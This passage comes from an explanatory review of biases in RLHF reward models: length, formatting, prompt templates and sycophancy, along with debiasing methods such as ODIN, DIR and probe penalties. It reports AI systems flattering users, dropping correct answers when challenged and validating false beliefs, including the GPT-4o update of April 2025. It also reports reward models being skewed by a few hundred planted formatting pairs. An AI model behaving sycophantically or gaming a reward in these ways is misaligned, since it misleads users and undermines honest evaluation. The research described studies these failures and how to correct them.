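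Bu's group also tested more directly whether ALBM adapts to the question. They took pairs of answers from four categories of another dataset: academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the opposite, and measured how much accuracy changed between the two versions. ALBM's reliance on length varied between the categories, and it followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than ODIN's did. However, the test covered only four categories, and human ratings may include some of the unearned preference for length that debiasing is meant to remove. The prompt head has the same weakness because it learns from the preference labels. If annotators overrate long answers to a certain kind of question, it can learn that such questions call for long answers.

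With other base models, ALBM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model, scoring 63.3% against 64.5% on Llama-3-8B and 62.9% against 63.3% on Vicuna-13B. It was more accurate than the ordinary model on a subset of HH and less accurate on Stack. In all four tests it was more accurate than ODIN and the balanced-data model. These tests used fixed pairs and involved no policy training. Bu's group also report that some combinations of model and data produced no length hacking in their preliminary experiments.

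## Formatting bias: lists, bold type and templates

Format bias is harder to train away than length bias. Every answer has a length, but only some contain a list, a bold phrase or an emoji, so many training pairs carry no information about format bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied six format features alongside length: bold type, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They measured who favours each feature, introduced a bias toward two of them into a reward model, traced it into trained policies and tried to remove it with a version of ODIN's two-head design.

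### What people, GPT-4 and reward models favour

In about 50,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the chosen answers contained bold type, compared with 4.5% of the rejected ones. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the chosen answers and 31.7% of the rejected ones. In about 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8% for bold type, and 61.7% and 50.0% for lists.

Zhang's group conclude that GPT-4 usually has a stronger preference for formatting than people do. The difference is clear for bold type, but lists were about 1.2 times as common in chosen as in rejected answers for both GPT-4 and people, and people showed the larger gap for exclamation marks. These counts also can't separate a preference for formatting from a preference for the models that use it. If better models happen to use more bold type, it will appear more often in winning answers even when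 nobody cares about it.

To isolate the effect of format, the group took answers by seven open models to Chatbot Arena prompts, selected those with a given feature and removed that feature. This gave 200 pairs per feature, each containing the same answer with and without it. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
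|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |

FsfairX is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. OffsetBias is the same model after further training on data designed to remove several other biases. That training left a considerable preference for bold and strengthened the one for lists. ArmoRM combines scores for several separate qualities, which may be why it is nearly neutral on lists, but it still favours bold almost every time. (The GPT-4 figure for lists is doubtful. The paper's own breakdown, 44.5% wins and 53% ties, works out at 71%.)

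These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, but are weak evidence of how strong it is. A reward model that added 0.01 for bold type would choose the bold version in nearly every pair of otherwise identical answers, yet the bonus would almost never outweigh a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting changed which of two different answers GPT-4 preferred. In one, the prompt asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers gave 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more rigorous notation. After the researchers bolded parts of the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one. They don't report how often this happens.

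Other judges also prefer structured answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested both reward models and language-model judges and found that they preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%.

### How a few hundred pairs plant a bias

The planting experiment started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores several answers to each prompt. Zhang's group kept the 71,600 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 point and used a version without bold type or lists as the clean baseline. They then added pairs made the same way as the test pairs, always labelling the formatted version as chosen. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-it, an open chat model, for one pass through the data.

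| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of one kind | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% of one kind | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% of one kind | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% lists | n/a | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

A share of 0.70% is about 500 pairs out of 71,600. The combined mixture has twice as many list pairs as bold pairs because bold tended to dominate when the two were equally common. Li and Cheng's group later reused these proportions in their own experiments on format.

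The Bradley-Terry loss helps explain why so little data is enough to bias the reward model towards a format. In an ordinary pair, the two answers differ in facts, tone, length and much else, so the reward model can raise the chosen answer's score in many ways. In a planted pair, the answers differ only in format, so everything else cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The model can lower the loss on that pair only by adding a bonus $b$ for the format. Every planted pair therefore increases $b$, and the other 99% of the data doesn't reduce it because it contains no bold type or lists.

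A reward model would learn this bias less easily from ordinary preference data, because people sometimes prefer a plain answer to one with bold type. The test was also as sensitive as it could be, because its pairs were built the same way as those planted in the training data. A reward model that picks the bold version in 88% of such pairs has certainly learned the bias, but researchers would have to examine policies trained with it to see whether the extra reward for bold type is large enough to matter.

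### From the reward model into the policy

Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling with Llama-3-8B-it, using a reward model with planted biases toward bold type and lists. As N grew, the share of answers containing bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose under the clean baseline reward model. For DPO, the group sampled five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs. Bold type and lists both became more common with all four reward models they tried, including the baseline.

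To compare training algorithms, the group switched from Llama-3-8B-it, which already formats heavily, to a starting model that almost never uses bold. Offline DPO trained on one labelled batch of the starting model's answers. Iterative DPO split the same 60,000 prompts into three rounds and sampled new answers from the updated policy in each. PPO scored new answers throughout training. All three used the reward model with both planted biases and queried it the same number of times. The win rate in the table is AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

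| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6 |

Offline DPO had few examples of bold type to learn from, since only about one in 270 of the starting model's answers contained any. The online methods could build on each increase, because once a policy uses bold type slightly more often, more of its new answers earn the bonus, and the next update starts from that higher rate.

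The table doesn't show how much of the increase the planted pairs caused, because it doesn't include a policy trained the same way on the clean reward model. An outside comparison suggests that planting may hardly be necessary. The iterative-DPO policy from *RLHF Workflow* started from the same model, but its reward model was trained without planted pairs. Zhang's group found bold type in 41.5% of that policy's answers and lists in 48.7%. The comparison is loose because the reward model learned from a larger mix of preference data, but ordinary data can evidently produce as much bold type as planted pairs do.

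The win rates are also somewhat suspect. They tripled under iterative DPO while the share of answers with bold type rose from almost zero to a quarter, and the judge is from the GPT-4 family, which strongly favours bold. Length control doesn't correct for this preference. Some of the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

### A second head for format

To remove the bias, Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN. They kept its two heads and its correlation term but replaced length with a count of a format feature, such as the number of bold words or list items, so that the second head takes up the format bonus. (The paper's text says that the evaluation used this second head, but its own loss ties that head to the format, so this is presumably a slip.)

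Bold type is rare in the training data, which causes a problem that did not arise with length in ODIN. If 2.5% of answers contain bold, about two in three batches of 16 answers have none. The count is then zero for every answer, so the correlation is undefined. If only one answer in the batch has bold, the correlation exists but depends on that answer. The group therefore sorted the pairs to put those with the feature together, which they call reordering, and skipped the extra term whenever all the counts were zero.

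The next table gives the preference for the formatted version on the 200 test pairs (50% is neutral) and accuracy on four sections of RewardBench. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Bold | List | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Bold head, no reordering | 56.0 | n/a | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
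| Bold head, reordering | 54.5 | n/a | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Bold and list, reordering | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

With reordering, the method removed nearly all of the measured bias with almost no loss of accuracy. Without reordering, hard-chat accuracy dropped by 8 points. Raising the weight of the extra term from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the bias a little further and usually lowered accuracy somewhat.

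Deleting every pair with formatting reduced the bias just as much but lowered accuracy more. It removed 57% of the training data, and Zhang's group attribute the lower accuracy to the smaller dataset. That is plausible, but they didn't delete 57% of the pairs at random for comparison. Pairs with formatting may also contain longer or more technical answers, from which a reward model learns things it can't learn from plain pairs.

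The group also argue that deletion leaves some of the bias, citing the 57.5% preference for bold in the clean baseline of the planting experiment. In the table above, the preference after deletion was 49.0%. With 200 pairs, chance can move a neutral reward model's score about 7 points either way, so both results are compatible with no bias. The increase in formatting under best-of-N and DPO is better evidence that some bias remained, unless the formatted answers were better.

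This study used the debiased reward model to re-rank eight models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, but did not train a policy on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up two places and Llama-3-70B-it moved down three. Without an independent ranking for comparison, the change shows only that formatting had affected the old scores. Other methods leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores for format features afterwards.

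### When one template wins whatever the prompt asks for

A reward model can also develop a preference that did not come from its labels. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues describe policies that write in one format after RLHF even when the prompt requests another.

The bias arises because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. The loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant $C(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$ does not change it. These constants can differ greatly between prompts, which would be harmless if they depended on the prompt alone. But if every answer collected for "write an academic paper" is an academic paper, nothing in the loss makes the reward model, which reads prompt and answer together, attach the constant to the request rather than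 to the look of the answer.

Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to anything that looks like an academic paper and 1 point to anything that looks like a short brief. The training pairs don't expose this difference because both answers in each pair have the same format. During RL, however, a policy asked for a brief will sometimes produce a paper. If the brief deserves 2 points on its merits and the paper 1.5, the reward model scores them 3 and 6.5, and training pushes the policy towards papers. A fixed-pair test in which both answers have the requested format would miss this problem.

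The proposed remedy, prompt bias calibration, adds a small linear layer that reads the reward model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and predicts the constant, $C$. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss,

$$\eta_c\Big[\big(r(x,y^w) - C\big)^2 + \big(r(x,y^l) - C\big)^2\Big]$$

so that $C$ approaches the average reward for the prompt. PPO then uses $r(x,y) - C$ as its reward.

The subtraction alone can't fix the problem as described. The layer reads the prompt before the answer begins, so $C$ is the same for every answer to that prompt, and subtracting it doesn't change their order. In the example, the paper would still beat the brief by 3.5 points. The subtraction can put rewards for different prompts on a similar scale, which makes PPO's updates less noisy. Any change in which template wins must come from the penalty's effect on the reward model during training. For a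 single pair, the best value of $C$ is halfway between the two scores, and the penalty then equals $\eta_c$ times half the squared gap between them. The penalty therefore discourages all large gaps, whether or not templates cause them.

Calibration changed the rankings in the examples that Wang and colleagues show. They trained on 50,000 prompt-answer pairs covering 20 requested formats, then asked GPT-4 to answer a prompt in several of those formats. For a request for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the ordinary reward model gave −3.01 to a technology article and −3.15 to an advertisement. After calibration, the scores were −5.76 and −4.19, so the advertisement came first. A diary-style account of a night under the stars and a personal reflection on AI also moved from second place to first, each for a prompt that had asked for something of that kind. These are three selected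 prompts, and the group give no error rate over a larger set.

Their PPO experiments started from Llama-2-7B and used a different dataset, a branch of Anthropic's HH conversations. They also built a method that calibrates length and prompt bias together. It subtracts each prompt's predicted average score before correlating the scores with length, which should help with a weakness of ODIN, whose correlation mixes answers to many different prompts. In the table, DROP is a reading test that requires some arithmetic, MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the last column is the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's chat section.

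| Reward model | MMLU | DROP | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | RewardBench chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.8 | 29.5 | 36.6 | 3.09 | 89.7% |
| ODIN | 42.3 | 29.8 | 39.4 | 3.12 | 85.2% |
| Prompt calibration | 43.8 | 31.6 | 38.5 | 2.98 | 74.0% |
| ODIN plus prompt calibration | 45.6 | 32.0 | 40.8 | 3.21 | 89.1% |
| Combined method | 45.9 | 31.6 | 38.8 | 3.67 | 88.2% |

Prompt calibration alone improved two of the three ability tests, but it lowered the MT-Bench score, and the reward model's chat score fell by almost 16 points. The combined method clearly raised the MT-Bench score and lowered the chat score only slightly. None of these tests measures whether a policy writes a poem when asked for one, so the problem that prompted the work has not been tested in the trained policies.

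### Requested, useful and decorative formatting

Most of these experiments treat formatting as irrelevant to quality. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption nearly explicit by setting 50% as the correct result for two answers that differ only in format. Whether 50% is the right target depends on how much the formatting helps the reader.

When a user asks for a table, a poem or five bullet points, the format is part of the task, and an answer without it is partly wrong. Other formatting is unrequested but useful, like the numbered steps in the shadow calculation, which let a reader check each step of the working. Some formatting is just decoration, as in one of Zhang's examples, where the task is to categorize a news headline. Both answers are "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the one in bold.

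The 200-pair tests mix these cases. Suppose a list helps in 30% of the pairs and makes no difference in the rest. An unbiased judge would choose the list every time it helps and half the time otherwise, or 65% of the time overall. FsfairX's 68.5% on lists would then be close to correct, and a method that lowered it to 50% would be overcorrecting. This reasoning doesn't justify its 95.5% on bold type, because bold would have to improve about 91% of the answers.

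The accuracy results also leave open whether the debiased reward model can recognise a helpful list. Before running RewardBench, Zhang's group removed the pairs in which only one answer had bold type or a list, because a format bias could have influenced the labels. This was a reasonable precaution, but it also removed the pairs in which useful formatting could have decided the outcome. The stable scores therefore show only that the model can still judge content.

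The two-head loss has no term for what the prompt requested. It only requires zero correlation on average, so in principle the quality head could reward lists where they help and penalize them where they don't. But it would have to learn this distinction from the preference labels, which are already biased toward formatting. Bu and colleagues' objection to length debiasing, that some questions call for long answers, applies to formatting with little change.

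Requested formatting is the easiest of the three to test because a program can often check it. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Long, Chen, Kan and colleagues, 2024) scores performance twice, once for answers that follow the required format and once for all answers. Scoring a policy both ways before and after debiasing would show whether it had stopped following format instructions. *CHARM* (2025), which calibrates reward models against Chatbot Arena's human rankings, comes closest to such a check. Its calibrated reward models were less sensitive to style changes, and using them raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 2.4 points on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as using a set number of bullet points. Reducing a reward model's sensitivity to style therefore needn't make a policy worse at following instructions, though many of IFEval's instructions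 are unrelated to formatting.

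## Sycophancy in reward models and in trained models

A program can count an answer's tokens or bold phrases, but labelling an answer as sycophantic requires knowing what the user believes and whether that belief is true.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and released the tests as SycophancyEval. Later experiments reuse three of them:

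- Agreement with a wrong claim. The user asks a factual question and adds a wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". The wrong guess cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected.
- Abandoning a correct answer. The assistant answers correctly and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
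- Praise of the user's work. The assistant comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution after the user has said that they like it or dislike it. The comments were often warmer when the user liked the text.

Unlike factual questions, poems have no reference answer, so to test for sycophancy, testers have to compare the comments the assistant gives on a poem with and without the user's opinion in the prompt.

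Sycophancy labels can easily be wrong, even for factual questions. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found that a detector trained only on opinion questions would learn to flag any agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They added questions with right answers and called a response sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. They also kept only questions that a Llama 2 model got right when the user expressed no view, since a model that doesn't know the answer may be mistaken rather than sycophantic.

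Other researchers categorise sycophancy differently. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways of measuring it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy. A classifier that read only the answers distinguished the modes with just 57.8% accuracy, but a linear boundary separated them perfectly in the model's activations from layer 14 onward. Labels based on the text alone may therefore group together behaviours that need different corrections.

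### Whether annotators prefer agreement

Sharma's group had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH data on 23 features, such as which answer is more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the annotators' choices with a logistic regression:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to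 be preferred.

This analysis doesn't separate warranted agreement from sycophancy, because GPT-4 did not have to assess whether the user's beliefs were correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes that distinction in three datasets: HH, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. A language model sorted the user's claims into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its labels for whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test answers.

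The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

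Overall, annotators only weakly preferred agreement, and much of that preference was for agreement with valid claims. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Some of that preference could come from other differences between the answers, since they were usually written by different models.

A reward model can become sycophantic even if its annotators were right to prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee's group points out that if a dataset contains many valid claims, the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general.

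### From a biased reward to a sycophantic policy

Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and had the reward model pick the best of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. For comparison, they made a "non-sycophantic" reward model by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for an honest answer that ignores their opinions or mistakes, and the assistant agrees. They did not change the reward model's weights.

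The ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the prompted one. As N grew, the answers it selected gave more biased feedback, but agreed with wrong guesses and repeated the user's mistakes less often.

Reinforcement learning produced a different mix of sycophantic behaviors. During Claude 2's RL training, biased feedback and repetition of the user's mistakes increased. In another RL run, with a 52-billion-parameter model and a different reward model, biased feedback increased again, but with agreement with wrong guesses rather than repetition of mistakes. Sharma's group did not train a policy on the prompted reward model, so their only evidence for that correction is from best-of-N sampling.

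They also found that the Claude 2 reward model preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a brief correction 95% of the time across 266 common misconceptions. The comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because people wrote the corrections without any explanation, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 samples according to another reward model. The Claude 2 reward model usually preferred corrections that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more labels of this kind may not solve the problem.

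Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why optimisation can push sycophancy in either direction. Suppose the user holds a false belief, and the starting policy agrees with it in a share $a$ of its answers. The ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new share of agreeing answers is

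$$a' = \frac{a\,m_1}{a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is its average over correcting ones. Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the policy agrees 30% of the time, all correcting answers have the same score, agreeing answers score 0.5 higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, agreement rises to 54%.

Comparing average scores can give the wrong prediction when optimisation is strong. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and 5% score 4, so agreeing answers average 0.2. With $\beta = 10$, the policy stays near its starting point and agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With $\beta = 1$, the few high-scoring agreeing answers raise agreement to 49%. A fixed-pair test would probably classify this reward model as favouring correction, since correction wins 95% of the comparisons.

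Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy overall and still encourage it on a large minority of questions.

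They also derive the smallest correction that would stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward when the user's belief is false and the answer agrees with it:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the first example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the bonus. This correction gives the policy closest to ordinary RLHF among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy does. But it leaves the starting policy's sycophancy in place, and it requires a detector that can identify when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the user. Shapira's group did not train a policy with this correction.

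### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to the reward. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

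This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that isolates the new signal's effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Memory could have contributed, since Bhattacharjee's group found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

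Shapira and colleagues suspect that thumbs ratings also make sycophancy worse because the person who asked the question judges the answer. If that person has a false belief, an answer that confirms it may look correct to them. In Chatbot Arena, where users also vote on answers to their own questions, the votes show a strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, which fits this suspicion. But none of these studies compared ratings from the asker and from someone else on the same questions.

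OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its deployment process. If users like being agreed with, a test of user preference has the same weakness as the reward signal.

### Subtracting a sycophancy score

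Papadatos and Freedman tried to detect sycophancy from the reward model's own internal state. They trained a linear probe, a single layer that reads the activations inside the reward model and returns a sycophancy score $S$. They then subtracted it from the reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda S(x,y)$$

The probe's training data contained about 400 labelled examples of four kinds: opinion questions, questions about whether a film review is positive, open questions such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy, and comments on poems. The probe reached 94% accuracy on held-out examples. It also scored sycophantic answers higher on political questions absent from its training data. Papadatos and Freedman set $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward across answers to the same prompt.

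The main test used UltraRM, an open reward model with 13 billion parameters, to choose among up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. GPT-4 then judged whether the chosen comments became more positive when the user liked the poem and less positive when the user disliked it. As the number of comments to choose from grew, the gap between these two conditions widened with the original reward but narrowed with the corrected one.

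The second reward model Papadatos and Freedman tried, Starling-RM, narrowed the gap even without correction, and subtracting the probe's score narrowed it faster. This is further evidence that reward models don't always favour sycophancy. Starling-RM was trained entirely on AI-generated preferences, so it may have picked up less human bias, but Papadatos and Freedman also suggest it may have been too small to learn to favour sycophantic answers.

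The poem test resembled part of the probe's training data, in which the "non-sycophantic" comment was always neutral. The probe could therefore have learned to penalise strong praise and strong criticism, which would also narrow the gap but make comments less useful on really good or really bad poems. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure how good the selected comments were, and left the trade-off with performance to future work. They also did not train a policy against the probe, which could have shown whether a policy trained with RL learns to give sycophantic answers that the probe misses.

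### A sycophancy weight that developers can see

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model in which sycophancy has its own weight. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, into 329 separate criteria. Their experiments used 89 of these. A language model scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum

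$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)$$

To score sycophancy, the grader compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance differs, the score goes up. This method doesn't require a known correct answer, so it suits feedback on poems. It would be less suitable when the user gives a good argument for their opinion, since a sensible answer may change in response.

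Gaebler's group had three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, rank sets of candidate answers according to the constitution, then fitted the weights to predict each model's rankings. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight for sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model trained on Gemma's rankings could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing.

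Developers can correct such a weight by hand after fitting, or they can constrain its sign in advance. The constraint allows only weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones, and the rankings determine their sizes. Gemma's reward could then no longer include a bonus for the sycophancy score itself, but it might not include a penalty either, because the weight could be zero. Other criteria with positive weights, such as some aspect of helpfulness, could still favour agreeable answers.

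In the main experiment, the group increased the penalty by hand and fine-tuned each model on the candidate answer with the highest reward for each training prompt. They then asked the trained model to rate texts from 1 to 5 after the user had expressed approval or disapproval. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the effect carried over to arguments, which the models had not seen in training. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because errors in the sycophancy scores could give a more sycophantic answer the highest reward.

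The group repeated their analyses with sign constraints and report qualitatively similar results, so the penalty also works in a constrained reward model. But this doesn't show how much the constraint achieves alone. In a separate experiment with planted gender bias, rubric rewards passed on little of the bias with or without sign constraints. The limited set of criteria seems to be the main reason.

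### How much evidence comes from trained policies

So far, the evidence from policies trained on a corrected preference reward comes from Gaebler and colleagues, whose models learned from answers selected in advance. The tests by Sharma's group and by Papadatos and Freedman went no further than best-of-N sampling. None of these studies used PPO or GRPO to train a policy on a preference reward model corrected for sycophancy, so they can't show whether the corrections still work when a policy keeps generating new answers and learning from their scores.

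A corrected reward may also have to remove sycophancy that arose before RL. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before RL began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 checkpoints from five model families. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint after further training, including the available checkpoints that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

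Two studies from 2026 used GRPO to change sycophancy, but with a different kind of reward. Bhattacharjee's group trained Llama 3.2 3B on scores from a language-model judge whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, policies trained with these values emphasised agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than policies trained with them suppressed. The group had searched for values likely to make the judge favour sycophancy, whereas randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. Changing the reward can therefore alter a policy's sycophancy through RL, though the effect was small even for values chosen to produce it.

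Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, replaced the preference reward model with a hand-built reward. For each of 800 questions, they wrote two contexts with evidence for opposite answers and recorded the policy's answer to each without pressure. They then added a claim of authority in favour of one side, at three levels of strength, and compared each new answer with the recorded one using a separate model that detects agreement and contradiction between texts. The reward favours answers that stick to the position supported by the context, and penalises hedging and agreement with the authority's opinion.

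The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the authority, so it can lower the score of a correct answer, though other parts of the reward raise the score in those cases. At first, training also made answers vague and shortened them to under 60 tokens. The group fixed this by adding supervised fine-tuning beforehand and strengthening the KL penalty.

Sycophancy fell in all five base models on the group's own measures, but those measures use the same text-comparison model as the reward, so a policy could improve on them by exploiting that model's errors. On SycophancyEval, a more independent check, the influence of a wrong answer suggested by the user fell by up to 17 points, although training included no prompts of that kind.

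## Debiasing by limiting mutual information: how the DIR method works

Most of the methods described so far handle only one kind of bias. ODIN and its format version need a count, such as the number of tokens or list items, to correlate with the reward, and the sycophancy corrections need their own probe or grader. In a December 2025 paper for ICLR 2026, Li and colleagues proposed one penalty for all three biases. Their method, Debiasing via Information optimization for RMs (DIR), trains a small classifier to guess a bias label from the reward model's internal state. For length, the label records whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. The reward model learns to predict preferences while making the label harder for the classifier to guess.

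### Mutual information and curved dependence

DIR aims to reduce the mutual information between the reward model's predictions and the bias label. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(u;v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}\right]$$

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. For independent variables, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is 0. Any dependence, linear or nonlinear, makes the mutual information positive. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats.

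Suppose a third of answers are short, a third medium and a third long, and a reward model adds 1 point to the medium ones. The Pearson correlation between length and bonus is exactly 0, because the rise from short to medium cancels the fall from medium to long. Yet anyone who knows the length knows the bonus. A medium answer with a bonus turns up in 1/3 of cases, compared with 1/9 if length and bonus were independent, which is a ratio of 3. A short answer without a bonus turns up in 1/3 of cases instead of 2/9, a ratio of 1.5, and the same goes for long answers. The mutual information is therefore

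$$I = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 3 + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 1.5 \approx 0.64 \text{ nats}$$

ODIN's linear penalty would not reduce this bias. Real biases are rarely so symmetrical, but they do curve. Zhao and colleagues found that the reward rises with length at first and then levels off. A linear penalty would apply to that curve, but the reward model could avoid it by making the reward fall for very long answers while still over-rewarding length among short ones.

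### The objective

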